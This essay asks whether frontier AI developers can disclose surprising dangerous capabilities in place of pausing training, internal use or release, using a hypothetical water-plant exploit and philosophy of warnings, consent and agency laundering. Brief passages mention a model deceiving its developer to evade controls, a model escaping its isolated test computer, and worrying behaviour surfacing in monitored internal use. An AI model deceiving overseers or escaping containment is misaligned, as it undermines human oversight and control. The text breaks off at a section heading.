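# Whether disclosing surprising AI capabilities can substitute for pausing development

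## Surprising capabilities, disclosures and pauses

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, sometimes discover that a new model can do something dangerous that they neither planned nor predicted. A developer can then pause some of its work, or disclose the finding to people outside the company and carry on. Whether disclosure can substitute for a pause is partly a moral question and partly a question about how rivals and governments react. It became a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy around regular published risk reports.

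In a hypothetical case, a company is a few weeks from finishing a model that should be better at mathematics and programming. A tester asks the model to review the control software of a water-treatment plant, and it finds a flaw and writes working code that would let an outsider control the pumps. The company did not train it to do this and had forecast, before training, that the skill would not appear until the next model at the earliest. Four hundred of the company's engineers already use an early version every day, a larger successor began training last month, and two rivals are perhaps half a year behind. The company could stop training the successor, take the model away from its engineers or shelve the launch. Or it could send its test results to the national cybersecurity agency, warn the water utilities, publish a summary and keep everything else on schedule.

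### Why a capability can surprise the people who built it

A surprising capability is something a model can do that its developer neither specifically trained it to do nor predicted. Developers can forecast a model's loss very well. Loss is a number they track during training that measures how badly the model predicts its data. It falls along a power law as the model, the data and the computing power grow together, so each tenfold increase shrinks it by roughly the same proportion. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that this regularity makes larger models a safer investment but gives little warning about any particular skill.

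Loss is easier to predict than performance on a single task because it averages over an enormous range of text. Performance on one task can improve sharply while the average barely changes. Arithmetic is the clearest example that Ganguli and colleagues give. Versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. A version with 13 billion managed 8 per cent, and the full model, with 175 billion, managed 80 per cent. Anyone extrapolating from the small versions would have predicted that the full model could not add these numbers.

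Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave such skills their usual name, calling an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the sceptics' reply that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under a smoother measure. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small models that differed only in their random starting point. They found that some jumps remain under a smooth measure, with one model learning a skill that another never learns.

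Whoever is right in that argument, a skill that improved steadily will still surprise its developer if nobody was tracking the relevant measure, and a sudden jump is not a surprise if somebody forecast it.

Other skills are present when training ends but go unnoticed because nobody has typed the right input. Ganguli and colleagues cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on a version of GPT-3 adapted for role-play. Players found inputs that got the game to discuss any subject, which gave them access to the general model. The company with the water-plant code was lucky that a tester asked about control software. Otherwise it would have launched the model without noticing the skill, and a customer might have been the first to find it.

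The definition of a surprising capability is imprecise, because a developer can expect a skill in general and still badly misjudge how soon it will arrive or how strong it will be. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic did not explicitly train its model Claude Mythos Preview to break into software, but it had been tracking its models' progress at such tasks.

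### What a model can do and what it did

A capability report describes what a model can do, usually based on tests, while an incident report describes something a model did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, produced a capability report when it found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. The testers had given the model network access and told it to attack, and nothing had gone wrong.

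Industry practice separates disclosing capabilities from reporting incidents. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, treats briefing a government on a novel capability as voluntary information sharing, which may be informal and continuous. Under its scheme, an incident report typically goes one way, from company to authority, after the event and within a fixed period. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades governance arrangements, also scores disclosure separately from incident reporting.

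The separation matters because most definitions of an incident are based on harm. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident if harm occurred, though *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that other definitions vary in how close to harm an event must come, and that near misses can be instructive. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, is somewhat broader. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The water-plant code meets neither definition, since a tester asked for it and the model complied. A government that relied only on incident reports would not learn of it until somebody used the code.

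Some findings belong in both kinds of report. If a model under test gets out of the isolated computer it runs on without being asked to, the developer has an event to report and new evidence of what the model can do.

### Three things a developer can pause

A pause stops training, internal use or release. A pause in training stops current runs and postpones scheduled ones, including fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. A pause in internal use stops the company's own staff and automated systems from using the model. A pause in release keeps it from customers and the public.

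In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett list four things a developer should stop when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities: development of that model and similar ones, deployment, access to similar models already on the market, and publication of related research. Similar models are included because whatever produced the capability once may well produce it again. Internal use is not listed separately, but Alaga and Schuett also want the developer to contain the model immediately, for instance by disconnecting it from networks, which would end most everyday use.

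Internal use deserves separate treatment because some dangers show up only there. Long tasks on live networks are hard to test in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the company held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model widely, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use.

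Withholding a release does not pause development. Suppose the water-plant company cancels its model's launch. The danger from outside users falls, but the four hundred engineers go on using the model, quite possibly to write code for its successor. The successor's training continues, and it will probably have the same skill in a stronger form. A thief could also copy the current model's files from the company's servers. Development therefore continues at least as fast as before. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, that staff had been using an early version since 24 February, and that work on the next generation of models was going ahead.

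Halting training does nothing about a model that customers already have, so Alaga and Schuett also propose restricting access. For the same reason, they oppose publishing the files of frontier models, since nobody can take those back.

A pause also needs a condition for ending it. Under their scheme, work resumes once the developer has analysed the capability and the model has reached a safety threshold, which they suggest setting higher than the danger threshold that triggered the pause. They define neither threshold, which matters because a company that chooses its own thresholds can make a pause as short as it likes.

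### Four features of a disclosure

Disclosure means that a developer tells people outside the company what it found. Disclosures vary widely in whom the developer tells, what it tells them, when, and what it does in the meantime.

A developer may disclose a surprising capability to a government body, outside researchers, people who can build defences, rival developers or the public. These recipients differ in the legal authority, means and time they have to reduce the danger. A water utility can repair its software but cannot order anyone to stop training. A rival can stop its own training, or it can take the news as proof that the capability is within reach and speed up. Alaga and Schuett write that a developer could tell rivals directly, by public announcement, or through a third party such as an auditor or regulator. They favour using a third party, partly because direct contact between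 competitors may raise antitrust problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an arrangement among developers that covers "capabilities of concern", those that could cause large-scale harm to society, as a category separate from threats and vulnerabilities.

A disclosure can range from a sentence saying that a model "may pose cyber risks" to full test records that a recipient can check. More detail helps defenders but may also help attackers, so a developer may have good reason to give some people more detail than others. When Carlini and colleagues publicly described Mythos Preview's abilities, more than 99 per cent of the software flaws it had found were still unrepaired. Their post therefore left out most of the details, and they conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Readers of such a summary can learn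 that a danger exists without learning enough to judge how large it is.

How much a disclosure helps depends partly on when it comes in the developer's own schedule. A regulator warned before the successor starts training has more left to decide than one warned on launch day. It also depends on how soon other developers reach the same capability. If the rivals really are six months behind, the utilities have about six months to repair their software, minus however long the company waits before telling them.

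The fourth feature determines whether a disclosure replaces a pause or accompanies one. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the developer that finds the capability stops work, and the other developers stop similar work when they hear of it, so the disclosure spreads the pause. A company that discloses the same capability but keeps training sends its rivals a very different message, because it has not started a pause for them to join.

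Ordinary reporting duties lack this feature. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a duty to report serious incidents into four elements: an addressee, a trigger, a timeframe and a consequence for failing to report. The addressee and timeframe match the recipient and timing of a disclosure. None of the four covers what the company does after reporting.

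The water-plant company could send its full test records to the cybersecurity agency the next morning and hold the launch until the agency replies. Or it could just mention the skill on page 90 of a document it publishes on launch day. In either case, it could truthfully say that it had disclosed the skill.

### Three claims about disclosure

People who discuss whether disclosure can replace a pause may have any of three claims in mind:

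1. Disclosure is required: a developer that finds a surprising and dangerous capability must tell somebody.
2. Disclosure is enough: a developer that has told the right people has discharged its duty and owes nothing more.
3. Disclosure is better than a pause: telling and carrying on leads to less harm than stopping.

The claim that disclosure is required is the most modest of these, and a supporter of pauses can easily accept it, as Alaga and Schuett do. Moral arguments about duties to warn, statutes, and the promises in developers' own policies all bear on it. A statute can settle whether a company has a legal duty to report, but not whether the company has done all it morally should.

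Whether disclosure is enough is mainly a moral question, but the answer depends partly on facts. If the recipient has no power to act, the argument that the developer has done its part looks much weaker. Experiments on how people behave after disclosing something are also relevant, since a warning achieves less than it seems to if it makes whoever gives it less careful.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of experts in which 93 per cent of 51 respondents agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a warning would be enough. But the survey offers limited help, because the sample was small and a respondent could agree while thinking that almost no capability is "sufficiently" dangerous.

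The claim that disclosure is better than a pause is about outcomes, so the evidence for it has to come from formal models of competing developers, field studies of disclosure in other industries, and what happened when AI companies did disclose. That claim is independent of the claim that disclosure is enough. If a pause would let a careless rival take the lead, and the agency that receives the disclosure has no staff to act on it, disclosure could be the better option and still fall well short of what the developer owes.

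Much also depends on whether the pause would apply to releasing a model or to training the next one. Carlini and colleagues give the best-known practical argument for disclosing capabilities while continuing development: defenders who get early access to a capable model can secure the most important software before similar models become widely available. This is a good reason not to withhold the model entirely, but a weaker reason to keep training the next one, because defenders could use the existing model during a pause in training. A developer might reply that it has to stay ahead to be the first to find the next dangerous capability and warn others. Whether that reply holds depends on what its rivals would do if it stopped, and on whether they would warn anyone themselves.

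## Whether a warning moves the moral burden

A developer that discloses a dangerous capability and continues development may feel that the problem is no longer its responsibility, because the right people now know and can decide what to do. Moral philosophers have examined this idea for decades, largely through one example about toxic waste.

### The walker and the curious woman

In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a town whose officials have to move hazardous waste from an illegal dump near people's homes, because it will eventually seep into the water supply if left there. Digging it up will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people. The officials therefore choose a remote new site, fence off both places, put up large signs, wet the waste down and move it in covered trucks when few people are about. They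 also warn everyone to stay indoors.

Two residents get hurt anyway. A man missed the newspaper stories, mailings, broadcasts and sound trucks, and went for his usual walk. A woman heard the warnings but wanted to see how the work was going, so she sneaked past the guards and climbed the fence. Scanlon stipulates that the officials did all that anyone could reasonably expect, so neither victim can complain about what happened. Yet the two cases seem different, apparently because only the woman heard the warnings.

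On Scanlon's account, the Value of Choice, the woman cannot complain because the officials had put her in a good position to stay safe before she went near the fence. The account starts from people's reasons for wanting a choice. Nobody wants the opportunity to breathe toxic dust, so here a choice is worth having only because it makes injury less likely. The warning is therefore a safeguard, like the fence and the covered trucks. Scanlon rejects the Forfeiture View, which holds that she gave up her right to complain by climbing the fence when she knew about the danger and could easily have stayed away.

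Scanlon's evidence is a man who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. He never decided to take a risk, but he seems to have no stronger complaint than the woman. Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) has a more everyday version. A gym is closing and tells its members to empty their lockers by 1 April. Scanlon means to go, forgets, and loses his shoes and tennis racquet to charity. He never chose to give them up, but the owners can point out that he had the choice.

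The two views often agree about who can complain, but someone who believes in forfeiture looks at what the warned person did, while someone who accepts the Value of Choice account looks at what the warner did beforehand. Scanlon thinks we overrate the victim's choice because it comes last, when we have stopped noticing the safeguards. The same can easily happen with an AI disclosure. If the company with the water-plant code sends its test records to the national cybersecurity agency and the agency does nothing, the agency's inaction is the most recent and most visible failure, and people may stop asking why the company was still training the successor.

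Someone harmed after a good warning may still have a claim to help. Stemplowska points out in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis* (2021) that on Scanlon's account, the curious woman who ignores a warning loses her complaint about her injury, but she may still have a claim to medical care. A developer could likewise give a good warning and still owe a water utility help with repairs.

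### What the critics add

Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), turned the example into a choice between two policies. Under Inform Everyone, the officials use their budget to send every resident a standard warning, which makes one resident, Curious, curious enough to visit the site. Under Vivid Warning, they pay for leaflets with graphic pictures of the injuries. Everyone who sees the pictures stays indoors, but the leaflets cost more, so fewer people get one, and Walker goes for his stroll unaware of the danger. Each policy leaves one person with severe and permanent lung damage. Voorhoeve expects most people to prefer Inform Everyone because Curious, unlike Walker, could have avoided her injury.

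Scanlon's account has trouble supporting that verdict. If a warning is valuable because it makes harm less likely, it was worthless to Curious, who would have been safer without it. Scanlon answers that warnings help people in general, and that officials can go by what people in general have reason to want. Voorhoeve replies that the officials already know how the population will react to each kind of warning. Governments routinely gather such information, for instance when deciding whether to put pictures on cigarette packets. Officials who know that a standard warning will lead somebody to climb the fence cannot describe that person as well protected.

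The Forfeiture View handles this case easily, but it goes wrong when the officials can make the waste less dangerous. Suppose they can dig under a cover, so that anyone who breathes the dust gets only a week-long cough. Voorhoeve calls this policy Low Emissions. Paying for the cover leaves too little money to get the warning to Walker, so he again goes unwarned and gets the cough. Curious stays at home because there is nothing to see. A believer in forfeiture would have to reject Low Emissions, which gives Walker a cough he could complain about, in favour of Inform Everyone, which ruins Curious's lungs but leaves her no complaint. Voorhoeve takes this as a reason to abandon the view.

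He proposes judging the situation of informed and capable people by the opportunities they have, and everyone else's by what happens to them. An opportunity is worth less if the person is strongly inclined to misuse it, and the reduction is larger when a bad choice would do more harm. On this view, Inform Everyone is better than Vivid Warning, because a real chance of avoiding lung damage is better than certain lung damage, even for someone as impulsive as Curious. Low Emissions is better still, because a certain cough is better than a strong temptation to ruin one's lungs.

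Low Emissions is the closest thing in the example to a pause. The officials reduce the danger at its source, fewer people hear the warning, and the town is still better off than it would be with a complete warning and the full danger. So a developer cannot assume that a very thorough disclosure makes up for leaving the capability as dangerous as it was. But Voorhoeve stipulates that the cover works, while people who oppose a pause by a single company doubt that the pause would reduce the danger.

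Scanlon defends his view by comparing warnings to vaccines, and Stemplowska objects to the comparison. If a vaccine works on 95 per cent of people, and nobody can know in advance whom it won't work on, then giving it to everyone lowers everyone's risk, including that of the people who later fall ill. Scanlon thinks a warning can protect even the curious woman in this sense. Stemplowska replies that we often know who will ignore a warning, and that for those people it is like a vaccine we already know will not work.

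A warning can also make things worse. Stemplowska asks what we would think of a vaccine that gave complete immunity to a disease but killed 5 per cent of recipients through a side effect. She also cites a real warning that failed badly, whether or not it made things worse. Australian television and radio warned that a tsunami from Chile was heading for Sydney, and hundreds of people stood on the beaches waiting for it. Some swam towards it. In AI, a warning could lead a rival to speed up. A developer that can foresee this reaction cannot count the announcement as protection against that rival.

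Philosophers dispute how far apart the two views are. Olsaretti, in *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), argues that Scanlon's account is incomplete and that a completed version may not differ from a plausible version of the Forfeiture View. Scanlon answered her in *Reply to Serena Olsaretti* (2013). A developer does not need to wait for this dispute to be settled, because even the Forfeiture View, as Voorhoeve describes it, applies only to a well-informed person who had a reasonable and accessible way to avoid the harm. Under either view, a company cannot shift a burden onto someone who could do nothing with the warning.

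### Four conditions for shifting the burden

The example and its critics suggest four conditions that a warning has to meet before it shifts any of the burden:

1. The people who receive it can understand what the danger is and how serious it is.
2. It reaches them while they can still do something.
3. They have a way to avoid the harm that they can afford and actually use.
4. The warner has already taken reasonable precautions at the source.

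Understanding does not require everyone to read every word. In Scanlon's example of a climbing gym, a man signs a waiver without reading it because he is trying to impress a woman. The waiver can still be valid, since he should reasonably have understood what he was signing. That reason would not apply if the form were in a language he could not read. A vague one-sentence summary of an AI capability is closer to the unreadable form.

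A developer controls the schedule and can easily give a warning too late for people to act on it, like a loudspeaker van that arrives an hour after the waste trucks. If a utility needs four months to replace its control software, a warning two weeks before launch mostly tells it what to expect, because it can't finish the replacement in time.

The town's warning works in large part because most people can easily stay indoors for a day. Stemplowska, by contrast, imagines being in Pompeii the day before the eruption, choosing between sheltering in a bath house and riding away on a horse that she cannot ride and that will throw her to her death. Her fate will reflect her choice, but neither option protects her. An agency that has emergency powers on paper but nobody qualified to use them is in much the same position.

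The condition about precautions comes from the officials' use of fences and covered trucks. If they had hauled the waste through town in open trucks and put all their effort into leaflets, the curious woman and everyone else would have a good complaint. For a developer, reasonable precautions include securing the model's files against theft and restricting which staff and automated systems can use the capability. They may also include pausing release, internal use or training, depending on how bad the danger is and how much a pause would reduce it. A warning therefore cannot replace a pause that was a reasonable precaution.

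These conditions cover only one way of losing a complaint. Stemplowska imagines the same waste in a country at war and so poor that officials have to move it at once, without fences or warnings. A resident who breathed the dust would presumably have no complaint against them. Developers sometimes argue similarly that the race with careless rivals leaves no time for ordinary care. The argument is sound if the emergency is real, but it is much weaker coming from a company that helped start the race.

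### Who has to hear the warning

In the town, the people who receive the warning are the same people who might breathe the dust. If only the mayor had been told about the trucks, the walker would still have had a complaint. AI disclosures are usually closer to this second case. A developer might warn an agency, for example, when the people at risk are a water company's customers who have never heard of the developer or the agency.

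This was a problem at Love Canal, in New York State, where the Hooker company had buried chemical waste on land that it later sold. According to the Online Ethics Center, Hooker did nothing to tell the homeowners what it knew. It explained in testimony two decades later that it had worried people might take a warning as an admission of liability, despite a clause in the deed of sale. Whatever effect the clause had between seller and buyer, the families living there learned nothing from it. Hooker's worry also suggests that it expected a warning to make it look responsible rather than release it from responsibility.

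A government can understand a warning if it has technical staff and receives full test records. An early warning gives it time to act, and its legal powers determine what it can do. But even a government with the understanding, time and power to act is acting on behalf of other people, so informing it shifts the moral burden only if it has the standing to decide for them.

Outside researchers are often the quickest to understand a finding. They can check whether the developer has exaggerated or underrated it, and they may find a defence. But they cannot order a company to stop, and they are not the main people at risk. Telling them is a good way for a developer to improve its own precautions. It does not give them a burden they had not accepted, except perhaps a duty to speak up if they find the developer is wrong.

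A public warning goes to the people at risk, but for most AI dangers they have no simple precaution like staying indoors. A household can store some bottled water in case an attacker shuts off the pumps, but it can do nothing comparable about a model that helps somebody make a pathogen. Voters can put pressure on a government, but this takes years, and a single voter has almost no influence on the result.

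The case that a warning shifts the moral burden is strongest when the warning is specific and goes to someone who runs a vulnerable system. If an AI company tells a water utility about a flaw, explains how to fix it and allows six months for the repair, but the utility does nothing, the utility bears much of the responsibility when an attack floods a pumping station. Residents downstream have a complaint against the utility, and also against the company if it could have prevented the attack by taking a reasonable precaution. Courts have developed similar conditions for product warnings and for therapists whose patients threaten someone.

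### A bystander and the source of the danger

A hiker who smells gas near a pipeline should ring the emergency number. Once she has given a clear location and someone has confirmed that a crew is coming, she has probably done all she has to do. If the pipeline company detects a leak, it should ring the same number and also close the valve, because it is responsible for the gas.

An outside researcher who discovers that a commercial model can write attack code is like the hiker. He did not build the model and cannot withdraw it, so telling the developer and the relevant agency may well fulfill his duty. The developer built the model, holds its files and decides whether to keep training the next one. Most moral traditions treat a duty not to endanger people as stricter than a duty to rescue them from dangers that others have created. Disclosure alone satisfies a duty to help, but whether the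 developer meets the duty not to endanger people depends on what it continues to do.

A developer could object that a surprising capability makes it more like the hiker, since it neither intended nor foresaw the danger. That is a fair excuse for creating the capability if the developer tested properly for such things, but it doesn't cover further training after the discovery. By then the developer knows what the model can do and what its successor will probably be able to do, so continuing is a deliberate choice. The town's officials have a stronger defense because somebody else dumped the waste, leaving it in place would have poisoned the water, and they were moving it for the sake of the residents who had to stay indoors.

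But the developer is also partly a bystander. If two rivals are six months from the same capability, it has learnt about a danger it does not control. A prompt and specific warning may be all it can do about the rivals' future models, and all it owes. It has separate duties concerning its own model, and a company that conflates these duties can make a warning about its rivals seem to answer questions about itself.

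### Asking permission

Asking people to consent to a risk gives them the chance to refuse it, which a warning alone does not. Häggström, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), illustrates the difference with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. The driver at least asked his passengers. If he had only announced that he was going to jump, he would have fully disclosed the risk, but nobody would think better of him for doing so.

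The comparison has limits, some of which Häggström sets out himself. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. A model might also do far more harm than the taxi, and far more good than saving five minutes. He thinks these differences on balance make the developer's duty of restraint stricter. That depends heavily on his view that the risk of human extinction is already at least 10%, which many people reject. The water-plant code could do serious damage, but it could not kill everyone on Earth. For a capability like that, the comparison shows that disclosure is different from consent, but not that consent is always necessary.

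A developer also could not ask everybody for consent. Medicine requires each patient's informed consent, and a patient can refuse. Häggström notes that if every person affected by a large engineering project had the same right, one refusal would stop the project, and technological progress would halt. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that a weaker standard should not be called informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

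Hansson's own test, set out in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), does not depend on individual consent. He starts from a presumption that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them. That right may be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this test because drivers endanger one another and all benefit from being able to drive. A frontier developer would have to show that the water company's customers gain from AI development overall, and that the risks and benefits are fairly shared. Disclosure helps the customers check that claim, but it doesn't produce those gains or make the sharing fair.

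Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) lists sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment. One is that the people involved are informed. Several others require experimenters to contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, scale up gradually, and be able and willing to stop. Others include approval by democratically legitimate bodies and a chance for people to withdraw. A developer that published everything it knew and kept training at full speed would meet the condition about information, but it would still have to show that it was containing the risk and was willing to stop. People would also have no way to withdraw from the risk if attackers had the water-plant code.

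An elected government is the natural candidate to consent on everyone's behalf. Häggström wants collective democratic consent, which he thinks would take elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who understood it. He wrote in August 2025 that none of this existed. Democracies approve dams and airports without meeting such a demanding standard, but those approvals usually come from bodies that can refuse, after neighbours have had a chance to object, and the harm stays mostly inside the country that decides. An American legislature has no obvious authority to accept a risk for people in Kenya. A national government seems good enough to decide on a danger confined to its own country's water supply, but no existing body clearly qualifies to accept a worldwide one. A government that allowed the work to continue would be deciding for billions of people who never elected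 it.

Scanlon's account supports a similar conclusion for a different reason. For ordinary risks, it is usually enough that people had a choice, whether or not they consciously made one. He accepts that when the stakes are very high, sufficient protection may require explicit and deliberate consent, and gives marriage and large transfers of property as possible examples. It would be odd to require more explicit consent for a marriage than for a risk to a whole country.

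Consent to one model also does not cover its successors. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of human extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against treating such a figure as an allowance for each new model. If every release carried a separate 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49 per cent (0.98^35). A government that accepted this year's model after a full disclosure would have agreed only to that model's risk. The developer would need to seek its consent again for the next model, preferably before training started.

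### When the recipient fails to act

Suppose the company warns the agency, the agency does nothing, and a year later a criminal uses the model to shut down the pumps. The company could say that other people's decisions stand between it and the harm. Lawyers and philosophers call this intervening agency. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the standard account in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, and just as the flames are dying out, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. We say the stranger caused the forest fire, because his free, deliberate and informed act came between the cigarette and the result.

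The criminal in the water-plant case resembles the man with the petrol, and the company can fairly say that he is the main culprit. But Hart and Honoré recognise that people can also be responsible for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm. If a decorator leaves a client's house unlocked and a burglar walks in, blaming the burglar does not excuse the decorator, because burglars are the reason for locking the door. Likewise, a model that can attack water plants needs precautions because criminals might use it.

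The agency's only fault was failing to stop the harm. That may be a serious failure, especially if the agency had the power to act, but the company is still responsible for its own model.

Michael Zimmerman argues in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. If so, the agency's failure need not reduce the developer's blame. A developer that thinks its share must shrink is assuming that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. If there were, it could reduce its share by emailing its test results to more agencies. With an equal split, it would keep half the blame after emailing one agency and a tenth after emailing nine, without having made anyone safer.

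Derek Parfit criticized the same arithmetic in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with an example about credit for doing good. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. I could be one of the four. If I go elsewhere, a fifth person will take my place, and I can save ten other people on my own. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the lives saved, I should stay, because my share would be twenty-five, which is more than ten. But then the ten would die needlessly. Parfit concludes that I should ignore my share of the total and ask what difference my act would make, including as part of what a group does together.

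Damages can be divided because they are a fixed sum of money. If the residents sue, a court can make the company pay 60 per cent and the agency 40 per cent. The company may also deserve less blame if it had good reason to believe that the agency would act, because its decision was then more reasonable given what it knew. This does not shift any blame to the agency, and the company has no such excuse if it knew that the agency had two technical staff and a backlog of a year.

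### The case for telling and carrying on

Developers can argue that a pause by one company would prevent very little, which is a better argument than claiming that a warning passes the blame along. If two rivals will have the same capability in six months, stopping may delay the danger by six months at most and leave development to less careful companies. Estimates of how much a lone pause achieves vary widely and depend on how rivals respond. If the true effect is close to zero, a pause looks more symbolic than protective.

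The same problem arises with climate change. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, discuss overdetermined harms, to which so many people contribute that the harm would happen without any particular one of them. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither makes a difference, since he would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit suggests that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. So a developer does not fully answer a complaint by saying that its rivals would have continued anyway. That reply has more force if continuing actually makes people safer, for instance because the developer finds flaws that its rivals would have left alone.

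Developers can also question whether the decision to pause is theirs to make. A pause delays medical research and better software for people who were not consulted about pausing either, and it may shift power between countries. A company with a few thousand employees has no mandate to settle such questions for everyone. On this view, the company should report what it has found to a legitimate public body, which would weigh the risks, much as a building firm that finds unstable ground reports it to the planning authority.

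This is a strong argument, and like the consent argument, it concludes that a company should not decide alone. But it does not justify a developer in carrying on as planned while the public body decides. A building firm that reports unstable ground does not keep pouring concrete while the authority reads the report. If the public body is the right one to decide, the developer has to leave the decision open by holding back whichever step the finding makes dangerous. For the water-plant company, this could mean postponing the launch and the successor's training for, say, sixty days, while the engineers keep using the existing model under tighter controls. If the agency approves the plan within that time, the company has a much better claim to have done its part.

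A company that warns an agency about a surprising capability should not have to wait indefinitely for a reply, because an understaffed agency could then stop an entire industry by not responding. But silence after sixty days is not approval. The agency may have read the records and seen no reason to object, or it may have had no staff to read them and no power to object. The company has to find out which before it can say that a public body made the decision.

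## Disclosure to those who cannot act

Suppose the national cybersecurity agency has two technical staff, a year's backlog and no legal authority over AI training, and the water-plant company knows this. The company sends its test records anyway, announces that it has briefed the government, and keeps training the successor on schedule. The announcement is true, and the agency may well welcome the records. But people who want to know why training is continuing will probably ask the agency, which had no say in the decision.

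Disclosing a surprising capability to people who cannot act on it may be responsibility laundering, which means passing a decision through others to seem less answerable for it while keeping control of it. Such disclosure is not always laundering, and an outsider often can't tell whether it is from the disclosure alone.

### The chair and her committee

The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham call the practice "agency laundering" in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). In their main example, a university department chair wants to get rid of phlogiston studies. She has the authority to do it alone, but she doesn't want to anger the department's phlogiston scholars, so she hands the curriculum to a committee and fills it with people she knows want the subject gone. When the scholars complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

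On their definition, someone launders her agency if five things are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She ensures that another person, body or process plays a causal part in it.
3. She presents that other party, openly or by implication, as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job.
4. She thereby obscures how much she herself caused.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for what happened.

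The definition is based on the view that a responsible person has a duty in the matter, helped to cause the outcome, and had the capacity and information to act differently. Other people can then fairly demand her reasons. The chair has blocked that demand, because her colleagues can ask why she set up a committee but don't know to ask why she wanted phlogiston studies gone. Blocking it is wrong even if the subject deserved to go. A developer could likewise launder a decision to continue training even when continuing was, on balance, right.

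Rubel and colleagues contrast her with a chair who also wants the subject gone and knows that any full committee will vote that way, but who delegates because she believes departments should govern themselves. The two look much the same to an outsider, but the democratic chair has only the delegation to explain, and she can explain it honestly.

Most of the definition easily fits the water-plant company. It is responsible for the successor's training, it presents the agency as the competent authority, and people conclude that a public body has looked at the matter and let it pass. If a journalist asks why training continues and the company answers that it has briefed the government, it has not given its reasons for continuing.

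The condition about a causal part fits less well. The chair's committee voted, so it helped cause the result, whereas an agency that cannot stop the training does not help cause it to continue. The company can still benefit from laundering by letting people assume that the agency had a choice. That pretence is arguably worse than the chair's, since her committee could have voted in a way she did not expect.

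### "We never anticipated this"

Two of the cases that Rubel and colleagues discuss concern surprising capabilities. In 2017 reporters at ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system would sell them advertising aimed at users in a category called "Jew hater", and that it suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that the company had "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true, but they still count the reply as laundering because it did not explain why Facebook had chosen to sell advertising with as little human checking as possible.

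They also imagine a manufacturer that sells an AI toy without fully testing whether it can knock over a toddler. If the toy injures a child and the manufacturer says machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have predicted the injury, that response is itself a form of laundering. The same is true of a developer that answers questions about its continued training by saying nobody foresaw the water-plant code.

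The ride-hailing company Uber is a closer parallel to a race between developers. Its app told drivers when high "surge" fares were likely, and so many drivers responded that the high fares sometimes vanished. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, said of surge fares that "the market is setting the price". But Uber had designed the fare system and sent the messages to drivers. A frontier developer that blames competition for its pace may describe its rivals accurately but leave out how much its own launches push them.

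The sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin shows how to use somebody else's judgement without laundering. The judge consulted a commercial risk score, and the state's supreme court upheld the sentence because he had given independent reasons for it. The court also barred trial courts from letting such scores determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. If the judge had only written that he agreed with the score, Rubel and colleagues would have counted that as laundering. By the same reasoning, a developer may cite an agency's opinion as long as the developer also gives its own reasons for going ahead.

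### What a recipient needs in order to hold anyone to account

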